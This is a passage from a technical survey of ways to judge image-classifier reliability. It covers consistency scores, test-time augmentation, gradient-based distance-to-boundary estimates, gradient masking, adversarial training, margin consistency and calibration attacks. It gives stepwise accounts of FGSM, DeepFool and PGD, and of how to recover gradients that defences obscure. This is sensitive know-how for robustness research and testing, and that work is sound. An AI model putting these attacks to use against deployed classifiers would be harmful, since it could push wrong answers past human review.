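Confidence outperformed the consistency score in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and confidence did better in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. The consistency score still scored at least 0.04 lower than confidence under three other definitions of confidence deviation, including two that respond to a change of class.

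Label stability does badly partly because it is coarse. With six copies it can take only seven values, and it can't rank the many images that share the top value. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, where a warning would be most valuable, label stability was at chance (0.508), while the margin reached 0.773. These figures are rough because each run had only about 15 errors in this range.

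The extra runs also make the procedure slow. On the laptop processor that Kalita and Singh used, it took 8 to 15 times as long as a single prediction.

Other researchers have also found plain confidence hard to improve on. Bernhardt et al., in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images and found that no advanced method consistently outperformed softmax confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, a model's own confidence captures most of the available information for ranking its predictions. These results make the Decision Consistency Framework's poor performance less surprising, though neither involves the framework's six changes.

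### Averaging over altered copies

A tester can also use altered copies without counting disagreements. Test-time augmentation averages the network's probabilities over several versions of an image. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, used the averaged probability of the originally predicted class as a new confidence:

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n} p_{\hat y}(x_i)$$

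where $x_0$ is the original image and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are its altered copies. They measured the result on a scale from 0, for the worst possible ranking of right and wrong predictions, to 100, for a perfect one. Averaging raised the score from 93.0 to 94.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 86.2 to 87.3 for the most accurate of three ImageNet classifiers. The gain was much larger on photographs of house numbers, from 69.0 to 83.9. There, a system that accepts at most 1% errors could act on 56% of the images, up from 17%.

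Kalita and Singh's results also favour averaging. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. They had wrongly predicted that no score of this kind would win on clean data. Their explanation is that averaging gives a better estimate of the probability that the prediction is right, while counting disagreements adds a noisier measurement of that probability.

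The figure of 0.939 doesn't prove that explanation, because the mirrored and shifted copies differ from the six used for the consistency score. The comparison on the 13 mixed architectures is fairer because both methods used the same kinds of copies. There, average confidence reached 0.865 and agreement between labels only 0.742. But ordinary confidence also reached 0.865, so averaging added computation without improving the result.

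Averaging can do harm when the altered copies no longer resemble the images the network was trained on. Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested this by reading the confidence from a single altered copy. Mirroring lowered the score only from 85.8 to 85.3 on CIFAR-100, but from 68.1 to 38.6 on house numbers, since a mirrored digit usually isn't a digit. Swapping the colour channels hurt the score more on CIFAR-100 than on house numbers. They used labelled images to choose a separate set of changes for each dataset, so anyone who uses the method needs labelled images too.

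Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, found much worse failures on medical images of 28 × 28 pixels. Averaging predictions over 50 altered copies lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest drop, on images of bowel tissue, was from 87.0% to 55.4%. The changes were far stronger than Kalita and Singh's, with rotations of up to 15° and random crops, and the networks were not trained on such copies. The average also left out the original image, though including it helped a good deal only when there was one altered copy, and very little when there were ten or more. This small study measured accuracy and calibration, not the ranking of errors, so it doesn't contradict the gains above.

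*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that simple changes to photographs of skin lesions, such as rotating or brightening them, led to inconsistent melanoma decisions for 16 of 101 lesions in one test set. Averaging over altered copies did not improve the model's AUROC for detecting melanoma.

### Noise and other corruptions

Stability is more likely to help when the clean logits are already distorted. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a public version of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They applied the six mild changes on top of the corruption.

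Over all corruptions combined, the consistency score still had a slightly lower AUROC than confidence (0.828 against 0.835). On the four kinds of noise, however, it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. The classifier was also most overconfident on these corruptions, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 0.38 on average.

Blurring was the most useful single change for noisy images. A score that used only the blurred copy reached 0.878, while the margin reached 0.753. Blurring removes part of the noise, so if the prediction changes, the noise probably caused the original prediction. Two noisy images with the same logits can therefore respond differently to blurring, depending on how much of the evidence for the prediction came from the picture rather than the noise. Kalita and Singh also found a gain on attacked images, where confidence is misleading by design.

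They then fitted a model that combines the consistency and confidence measurements into one score, using various sets of labelled images. Its advantage on noise, compared with a model that used confidence measurements alone, depended almost entirely on having seen noise before:

| Labelled images used for fitting | Gain in AUROC on noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
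| Other corruptions, without any noise | +0.002 |
| Clean images | +0.009 |

On blurred images, fitting on the other families of corruption lowered the AUROC by 0.046, so using the consistency measurements was worse than leaving them out.

Kalita and Singh seem to go slightly too far in concluding that these measurements help only under a shift that the system has already seen with labels. The consistency score needs no labels, and it beat the margin on all four kinds of noise. Someone who knows that a camera produces noisy images in poor light could reasonably check whether predictions survive blurring. A combined score, meant for users who don't know what kind of corruption to expect, didn't work. The figure of 0.878 for blurring is probably a little optimistic, because Kalita and Singh chose blurring after comparing the six changes on these images.

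Making the mild changes stronger didn't help on clean images. At the highest of five strengths, the consistency score's AUROC on the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

### Stable but unreliable models

A badly trained model can also have a high consistency score. The network whose last layer was trained for only 50 steps had an accuracy of 0.793 and an average confidence of 0.255, but its consistency score was 0.945. The same network with a fully trained last layer scored 0.955.

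The consistency score can rise without any prediction becoming more stable, because it depends on the size of the logits. Dividing all the logits by a large number, as in temperature scaling, makes the changes in confidence smaller but leaves every label flip in place. Erratic models are easier to detect. When Kalita and Singh randomly switched off 90% of the inputs to the last layer during testing, label stability fell to 0.249 and the consistency score to 0.477.

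One remedy is to count stability only when the model is also confident. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, define the effective invariance of a prediction as $\sqrt{c\,c'}$ if the original and altered images get the same label, and zero otherwise, where *c* and *c′* are the two confidences. For the undertrained network, average effective invariance could not be much above 0.26. Across 150 ImageNet models, this measure correlated strongly with accuracy, even on test sets where a measure that ignored both confidence and the predicted class did not. But this result is about ranking whole models, and doesn't show that effective invariance identifies individual errors. For the undertrained network, comparing average confidence with accuracy would also be simpler, and the two differ by 0.54.

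On the retinal scans, models have the opposite problem and give wrong answers that are stable and fairly confident. Kalita and Singh subtract a model's average consistency score from its accuracy. For one frozen network, the result is 0.629 − 0.930 = −0.301, meaning the model is wrong far more often than it is unstable. Training the entire network on retinal scans narrowed the gap to −0.156.

Part of the cause was a mismatch between the training and test data. In the training set, 47% of the scans showed healthy retinas and only 8% showed drusen (small deposits under the retina), while in the test set all four classes were equally common. The frozen network recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on the rest were as stable as its other answers.

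If the class shares are known, a tester can correct for them by adding log(test share / training share) to each class's logit. This adds log(0.25/0.08) = 1.14 to the drusen logit and subtracts 0.64 from the healthy logit, which raises drusen by almost 1.8 relative to healthy. Across all the retinal models, the correction raised the share of drusen scans the models recognised from 14% to 53% and shrank the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162.

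Kalita and Singh also produced the effect deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training data. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, yet kept its answers for them under 82% of the mild changes. Class imbalance is therefore a convincing explanation for part of the retinal result, but the rest of the gap remains unexplained.

### Predicting failures under physical changes

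Most of this evidence comes from a single preprint on small images and fairly small networks. Kalita and Singh used larger ImageNet networks mainly with frozen weights, and they trained the CIFAR-10 networks fully but only once each. The nearest independent test is by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who examined 44 classifiers on ImageNet photographs in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. They studied a different question, trying to predict which correctly classified images a classifier would get wrong after the image was displayed or printed and then photographed again.

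For each image, Wei and colleagues averaged the probability of the correct class over 18 artificially corrupted copies. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on printed ones. The 20% with the lowest ordinary confidence contained 58% and 36%. Averaging over 18 gentler changes, such as shifts and small adjustments to tone, raised these shares only to 60% and 37%, so the choice of changes mattered more than the averaging.

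These gains are compatible with Kalita and Singh's negative result, because an image's response to artificial corruption can help predict its response to a camera even if it is little help in judging whether the original prediction was right. The information was also specific to each image. When Wei and colleagues swapped the scores between images of the same class, the AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints.

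Wei and colleagues also tried the drop in confidence, which resembles confidence deviation, and the share of copies that the classifier still got right, which resembles label stability. Both scores had a lower AUROC than the averaged probability. The order was less clear when the tester could check only a few images. For example, on prints with a budget of 10%, both scores found more failures than the average did. An adapted version of the scoring rule from *A3Rank* (2024) also slightly beat the average there. That rule looks for overconfident mistakes by comparing an image's prediction with those for its altered copies.

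The ranking fell to nearly chance for the most severely degraded prints (AUROC 0.512). Wei and colleagues also first explored the method on the same images they later used to evaluate it. The advantage under mild conditions remained when they swapped the development and evaluation halves, but both halves came from the same pool of 1,000 photographs.

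## Estimating the distance to a wrong answer from the gradient

The mild changes in the last section reveal little about how close the decision boundary is, because they are not directed toward it. A tester who can compute gradients can estimate the distance by dividing the correct answer's lead by the fastest rate at which a change to the input can reduce that lead. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

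### Deriving the estimate

Let *c* be the correct class and $g_k(x) = z_c(x) - z_k(x)$ its lead over a wrong class *k*. For a small change *r* to the input,

$$g_k(x + r) \approx g_k(x) + \nabla g_k(x) \cdot r$$

where the gradient $\nabla g_k$ lists how fast the lead changes with each input value. If *r* has size $\lVert r \rVert_p$ in the chosen norm, it can reduce the lead by at most $\lVert \nabla g_k \rVert_q \lVert r \rVert_p$, and a change in the best direction reduces it by exactly that much. The norm *q* is the dual of *p*, which means that 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1. Setting the lead to zero and taking the nearest wrong class gives the estimated distance:

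$$\hat\rho_p(x) = \min_{k \neq c} \frac{g_k(x)}{\lVert \nabla g_k(x) \rVert_q}$$

The L2 norm is its own dual. The dual of L-infinity is L1, because an attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε gains ε times the absolute gradient at each pixel. The dual of L1 is L-infinity, because an attacker with a limit on the total change does best to put all of it into the pixel with the largest absolute gradient.

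For the earlier linear classifier with 10,000 pixels and a margin of 1.0, the gradient has an L1 norm of 100 and an L2 norm of 1.0. The formula therefore gives the same distances as before, 0.01 in L-infinity and 1.0 in L2.

If the prediction is already wrong, replacing *c* with the predicted class gives the estimated distance to a label flip.

### Why the runner-up may not be nearest

The class with the smallest lead is not always the class with the smallest ratio. Take the three-class example again, with logits (4.0, 3.0, 0.0), and suppose the gradients of the two leads have these sizes:

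| Wrong class | Lead | L2 norm of gradient | L2 distance | L1 norm of gradient | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Third | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 40 | 0.10 |

Under the L2 norm, the third class is the nearest wrong class, even though its logit is much lower. Under the L-infinity norm, the runner-up is nearer, because its gradient is spread over more pixels and an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change all of them. The nearest wrong class can therefore depend on the norm as well as the image.

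*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the inputs to which a linear classifier gives one label as a region with flat faces. On each face, the score for that label ties with the score for another class. The distance to a label flip is the distance to the nearest face. The runner-up's face is certain to be the nearest only if the gradients of all the leads (the top score minus each other class's score) have the same norm.

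Checking every class requires the gradient of every logit, or a thousand gradients for an ImageNet classifier. A tester can save time by checking only the classes with the highest logits, but may miss the class with the nearest decision boundary.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same linear approximation to build an attack that needs only one gradient. The tester fixes an L-infinity budget ε and moves every pixel by that amount in the direction that increases the training loss *J*:

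$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x, c)\bigr)$$

For a linear model with two classes, the fast gradient sign method finds the change that increases the loss most when no input value may change by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate to 99%.

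With more classes, one step can't aim at all of them. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and its gradient is a mixture of the gradients of the leads:

$$\nabla_x J = -\sum_{k \neq c} p_k \nabla g_k$$

The gradient weights each wrong class in proportion to its probability. In the three-class example, the weights are 0.27 for the runner-up and 0.01 for the third class, so the step moves the input mostly toward the runner-up, even when the third class is nearer.

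The method still works well on ordinary networks. With ε = 0.1, one convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. That ε applied to preprocessed images, so it isn't comparable with the ε of 8/255 used in later tests.

### DeepFool

One step tests a single budget. To look for the smallest change that flips the label, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeat the first-order estimate, recalculating the gradients after each step. Their algorithm, DeepFool, works as follows for L2:

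1. Start from the original image and record its predicted class.
2. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
3. For every other class, divide the original class's lead by the L2 norm of that lead's gradient.
4. Choose the class *l* with the smallest result and move the image to the estimated tie with it, by adding $-g_l \nabla g_l / \lVert \nabla g_l \rVert_2^2$.
5. If the predicted class is still the original one, return to step 2.
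6. Add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02, because the procedure often ends on the boundary instead of just past it.

For L-infinity, step 3 divides by the L1 norm, and step 4 moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that reduces the lead.

In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) ran the procedure on 16,500 ImageNet photographs with two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-19. Most images needed fewer than four rounds. The smallest change that led to a wrong answer varied in size by several orders of magnitude between images but tended to be similar for images of the same class.

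DeepFool's perturbations are much smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method. On a CIFAR-10 network, their length averaged 2.3% of the image's, compared with 12% for the sign method. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the figures were 0.19% and 4.7%. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both methods in L2, whereas the sign step is designed for L-infinity. They also used a single ε for the sign method, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, while DeepFool found a separate size for each image. The search used by Szegedy and colleagues gives a fairer comparison. It found changes averaging 2.4% on the same CIFAR-10 network but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 for DeepFool.

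Some of these changes are too small to be kept when the image is saved to a file. If an image has a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, a change of 0.19% of the image's length, spread evenly, is about a quarter of a brightness step per pixel. Rounding to 8 bits could undo most of it. A distance this small shows that the classifier is fragile, but an attacker who must submit an ordinary image file would need a larger change.

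DeepFool chooses the nearest estimated tie between classes at each step without looking further ahead, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. Its result is an upper limit on the distance if the tester confirms that the final image changes the label. The first-order estimate doesn't give an upper limit because it produces no altered image to test.

### Flat probabilities

A tester who uses probabilities instead of logits can get a very misleading distance. With two classes and a margin *m*, the confidence is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

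$$\nabla p = p(1 - p)\,\nabla m$$

At a margin of 10, *p* is 0.99995 and *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.000045. If the margin's gradient has an L2 norm of 5, the estimated distance to a tie is 10/5 = 2. The gradient of the probability has a norm of only 0.00023. The probability must fall by 0.5 to reach a tie, so this gradient gives an estimate of 0.5/0.00023, or about 2,200. If the margin is close to linear, the second estimate is too large by a factor of about 1,100.

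This problem, called saturation, also affects attacks. The gradient of the loss contains the same tiny factor, so rounding errors can overwhelm it. Taking the sign of the gradient removes its scale, but can't restore a gradient already rounded to zero.

When the probability's gradient is close to zero, temperature scaling can enlarge it. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the margin from 10 to 1 and the margin's gradient from 5 to 0.5, but makes the probability's gradient more than 400 times larger. The distance estimated from the logits stays the same, because the margin and its gradient shrink by the same factor.

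*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that saturation can make a defence look effective. Several training methods had produced extremely overconfident models that seemed to resist attack, but ordinary temperature calibration significantly reduced their measured robustness. Extremely underconfident models also seemed more robust than they were, but calibration was less effective for them, and the attacker had to search for a temperature that made the attack succeed.

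### Curvature

Using logits doesn't help if the slope changes along the way. Suppose that the margin at a distance *t* in the steepest direction is

$$m(t) = 1 - 0.1t - 2t^2$$

At the original image the slope is −0.1, so the gradient estimate puts the flip at *t* = 10. The squared term soon outweighs the linear one, and the flip occurs at about 0.68. The estimate is almost 15 times the true value, which makes the classifier's prediction look far safer than it is.

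DeepFool doesn't correct this error. Its first step goes to *t* = 10, where the margin is −200 and the label has changed, so the algorithm stops and returns a length of 10.2. The tester can find the flip at 0.68 with a binary search between the original image and the final one.

DeepFool works better when the slope becomes gentler. For a margin of 1 − 2*t* + 0.9*t*², the first estimate is 0.5, which is too short. The next two rounds move the image to about 0.70 and then 0.756, close to the true boundary at 0.760. Repeating the estimate therefore works well for correcting distances that were too short, but a step that is too long ends the search.

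The tester can also detect curvature with little computation by moving the image a short way in the estimated direction, running it through the classifier, and comparing the new margin with the linear prediction. At *t* = 0.5 in the first example, the linear prediction is 0.95, but the true margin is 0.45.

Some researchers include curvature in the estimate. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) mentions a second-order version of the CLEVER robustness score. This version requires functions that can be differentiated twice, which rules out networks with the common ReLU activation. The paper uses its own score, Quad-CLEVER, to predict how much computation various attacks will need, and doesn't claim that the score gives a safe radius.

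Even a correct distance in one direction leaves out much of the boundary's shape. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) searched for sets of independent directions in which small changes flip the label. For some CIFAR-10 images, it found 50 such directions, the most the search allowed. Blocking only the gradient direction would do little to protect these images.

### Gradient masking

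Saturation and curvature occur in ordinary networks, but a defence can also make gradients useless, deliberately or by accident, while leaving the classifier as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the estimated distance is infinite. An attacker can still flip the label by moving some pixels past a rounding threshold.

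Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defences' designers had chosen. They also described how to recover a usable gradient:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
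| Gradient missing or wrong | Rounding the pixels | Run the rounding as usual, but compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged |
| Gradient random | Randomly resizing each image | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Gradient vanishing or exploding | Repeatedly processing the image before classification | Rewrite the search in terms of variables that avoid the repeated steps |

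One sign of gradient masking is that increasing the attack's budget does not reduce accuracy further. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so an effective attack should succeed at least as often with the larger budget, and usually much more often. With no limit on the change, it should succeed on every image. If accuracy stays at 60% as the budget grows to half the brightness range, this suggests the attack is failing, because the attacker could then turn every image grey.

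Another symptom is that black-box attacks, which don't use gradients, do better than attacks that do. An attacker who has the gradients can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a better black-box result means that the gradients are misleading. Random changes rarely find the boundary, as the linear example showed, so if one of 100,000 random changes flips a label that a gradient attack of the same size could not, the gradient attack is at fault. Athalye and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign if a single gradient step does better than many.

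These tests need a reasonably strong attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method failed on some images even with a very large ε, although their networks had no defence. A single long step can overshoot, so the test with unlimited changes should use an attack with many steps, like those in the next section. Passing all of the tests doesn't rule out masking, since Athalye and colleagues note that their list may not cover every case.

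### How adversarial training changes confidence

Adversarial training, as developed by Madry and colleagues, is the better known of the two defences that did not mask their gradients. It trains the network on attacked images, adjusting the weights to minimise the average, across images, of the highest loss an attack can cause within the budget. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way still classified 47% of images correctly under attack with a budget of 0.031.

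Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an earlier version, in which clean images and images altered by the fast gradient sign method counted equally in the loss. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes fell less, from 97.6% to 81.4%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or higher and the confidence above 97%.

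Wu and colleagues explain why training on worst-case changes should suppress confident mistakes in particular. If a wrong class has a probability of at least *p*, the correct class has at most 1 − *p*, and the loss is at least −log(1 − *p*). Suppose the average worst-case loss is *L*. The share of images with such a mistake somewhere within the budget can then be no more than

$$\frac{L}{-\log(1 - p)}$$

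With an average loss of 0.5, the limit is 22% for mistakes with a confidence of at least 0.9, and 11% for those of at least 0.99. For a confidence of at least 0.5 it is 72%, so the network may still make many low-confidence mistakes. However, the guarantee concerns the true worst case, while training can only use the changes that its attack finds.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a system could exploit this by rejecting predictions with low confidence. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, looking for the most confident wrong answer within the budget:

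| Network and budget | Images with a successful attack | After rejecting confidence below 0.90 | After rejecting confidence below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained, 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |
| Ordinary, 0.010 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

Rejection was useless for the ordinary network. It worked well for the adversarially trained network at the smallest perturbation budget, but the stricter threshold also rejected about a quarter of the clean images.

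In a separate test in the same paper, Wu and colleagues used a budget of 0.030 and searched for wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. They found them for 277 of 300 images with the ordinary network, but for only 26 with the adversarially trained one. That is less than 9%, whereas the table gives 29.7% for the same network, budget and threshold. The search probably missed many confident mistakes, so the result looks more encouraging than it should.

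*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports that a range of robust networks are less overconfident, and that their confidence can help reject mistakes on both clean and attacked images. But it also reports that these networks seem to overfit to the attacks used in training. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a more direct way to lower confidence, which looks for the highest confidence near untypical inputs and trains the network to reduce it.

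### Ranking images by their logit margin

Estimating a distance for every image takes many gradients, and a search takes longer still. For some adversarially trained networks, the logit margin alone gives nearly the same ranking. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one closer to the decision boundary also has the smaller logit margin:

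$$d(x_1) \le d(x_2) \iff m(x_1) \le m(x_2)$$

where *d* is the distance to the boundary and *m* is the logit margin. They prove that this is exactly the condition for using the margin to identify fragile predictions. If it holds, then for every budget there is a margin threshold that separates the images an attacker can flip from those that are safe. To find it, take the vulnerable image that lies furthest from the boundary and use its margin.

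If the condition fails, some image is closer to a wrong answer than another image but has a margin at least as large. When the perturbation budget equals the closer image's distance, only that image is vulnerable, but any margin threshold high enough to flag it also flags the safe one.

The first-order estimate puts distance at roughly the margin divided by the slope, which suggests that margins rank distances well if the slope is similar for all images. An upper limit on the slope is not enough to ensure this. Even if no slope exceeds 1, two images at distances of 1 and 2 can have margins of 0.9 and 0.5, which would rank them in the wrong order. Such a limit does give a guaranteed safe distance, which a later section covers. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margins rank distances consistently when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances near the boundary, up to a constant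 factor. The correlations they measured between distances in the input and distances in those layers support this but don't prove it.

To test for margin consistency, they estimated distances with an attack that looks for the smallest flip. They then calculated the Kendall correlation between distance and margin, which compares the order of every pair of images. A correlation of 0.75 means that about seven pairs in eight are in the same order, ignoring ties. They also measured how well the margin identified images that an attacker could flip within the usual budget:

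| Adversarially trained networks | Kendall correlation | AUROC | Safe images flagged in order to catch 95% of vulnerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity: 17 networks | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity: 2 exceptions | 0.28 and 0.43 | 0.67 and 0.83 | 83% for both |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity: 13 networks | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2: 10 networks | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
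| ImageNet, L-infinity: 5 networks | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

The estimated distances agree well with AutoAttack. The share of correctly classified images with an estimated distance above 8/255 differed from AutoAttack's robust accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

Margins are not comparable across networks. The threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images was 1.20 for one network and 11.04 for another, so a tester has to attack some images to set the threshold for each network. With 500 attacked images, Ngnawé and colleagues estimated robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images to within about 1 to 3 percentage points for the 17 consistent networks. The average errors for the two exceptions were 11.1 and 14.7 points.

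Both exceptions came from training methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly. Such training may have made the slopes less uniform, but nobody has shown that this caused the exceptions, and one of the methods gave a correlation of 0.66 when used for L2.

For such networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict distance from the internal features that feed the last layer. They used 5,000 training images whose distances they had measured by attack, holding out 1,000 for validation. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for one network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. For the second network, catching 95% of the vulnerable images meant flagging 33% of the safe ones, down from 83%. For the first, it still meant flagging 51%.

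A network can increase its margins by scaling up its logits, without moving the boundary, so margin consistency doesn't justify training for larger margins alone. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) penalises correct-answer margins below 1, but discourages this shortcut by also penalising predictions that change when the input does.

*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies the idea to microscope images of lung tumours. It repeats the restriction that distances mean little in networks without adversarial training, because nearly every image is close to the boundary.

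The evidence for large networks is limited. Ngnawé and colleagues used only 1,000 ImageNet images. The most robust of their five ImageNet networks, a small vision transformer with 48.1% accuracy under attack, had the weakest correlation (0.63). Anyone using margins to rank predictions from the more robust ImageNet networks now on RobustBench should first measure the correlation on a sample of attacked images.

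## Searching for the worst change in confidence

DeepFool stops at the first label flip it finds. To measure how much harm a given budget allows, a tester needs a search that keeps making the output worse for as long as it can. Most such searches try to change the label. A search can also change the confidence without changing the label, which harms any system that uses confidence to decide which predictions a person should check.

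### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Madry and colleagues used for adversarial training. It takes many small steps of the fast gradient sign method and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. For an L-infinity budget ε, it works as follows:

1. Choose an objective *L* that grows as the output gets worse, such as cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability).
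2. Start from a random point within the budget by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel.
3. Compute the gradient of *L* at the current image and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that increases *L*.
4. Project the result back into the budget. If a pixel is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, move it to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times and keep the worst image found.
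6. Start again from other random points and keep the worst image overall.

With Π for the projection, steps 3 and 4 are

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\bigr)$$

Suppose a pixel's original brightness is 120 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing towards brighter values, the pixel moves to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel moves back down, a correction that a single-step attack can't make.

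For an L2 budget, the search moves a distance α along the gradient itself. If the total change is then longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

The steps must be large enough for a pixel's change to go from one limit of the budget to the other. A change that starts at −8 can't reach +8 in ten steps of 1, so the step size times the number of steps should be at least 2ε. If the steps are very large, though, the changes jump between the limits and miss the values in between.

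Restarts help because the search can get stuck at a point where every small step improves the output, even though a much worse point exists elsewhere. If one start has a 20% chance of finding an existing flip, ten independent starts have an 89% chance. In practice the tester doesn't know the chance for a single start, so they have to find the number of restarts needed by trial.

### Cross-entropy and margin objectives

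The search usually maximises cross-entropy, and the main alternative is to minimise the correct-answer margin. These objectives can rank changes differently. Suppose the first class is correct and the budget allows two changes, which give logits of (2.0, 2.1, −3.0) and (2.0, 1.9, 1.9). The first change flips the label but leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.47. The second lowers that probability to 0.36 without flipping the label. Maximising cross-entropy would therefore select the second change and miss the flip, so minimising the margin is better for a tester who is looking for flips.

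The margin also avoids the saturation that can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. But each step targets only the current runner-up, which may not be the nearest wrong class. The tester can avoid this by running a separate search against each wrong class or, if there are a thousand classes, against the few with the highest logits.

AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench figures, combines four attacks because one that works well on some networks may fail on others. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a margin divided by a measure of the logits' spread, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. The third attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't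 stop it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack flips 60 images out of 100 and another flips 50, with 30 in common, together they flip 80.

A search can prove that a harmful change exists by finding one, but failing to find a flip doesn't rule one out among the changes it didn't try. The worst change it finds gives a lower bound on the possible harm. For example, if the lowest margin PGD finds is 0.4, the true minimum is 0.4 or less and may well be negative.

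### Attacks that keep the label

AutoAttack measures how often the predicted class changes, so it doesn't show how far confidence could move on images whose predicted class stays the same. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied attacks that move the confidence as far as possible and reject any change that alters the predicted class. The network's accuracy stays the same, so someone who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack. Lowering confidence can send reviewers more uncertain cases than they can handle, and raising it can let a wrong answer skip review.

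Obadinma and colleagues define four forms:

| Attack | What the search does |
|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Shrinks the gap between the highest and second-highest probabilities |
| Overconfidence | Raises the highest probability toward 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones |
| Random confidence | Moves each confidence toward a random target between 1/*K* and 1, for *K* classes |

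The maximum-miscalibration attack requires the correct labels because they determine whether to raise or lower the network's confidence on each image. The other three attacks need only the network's output.

Galil and El-Yaniv had already attacked uncertainty scores in 2021. As Obadinma and colleagues describe it, that attack moved correctly classified images closer to the decision boundary and misclassified ones further away, without causing new errors. This is the same pattern as maximum miscalibration, and it degrades the ranking of predictions as well as their calibration. If the attack succeeded completely, every wrong prediction would have higher confidence than every correct one, so confidence would have an AUROC of 0 for identifying correct predictions.

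### The highest possible calibration error

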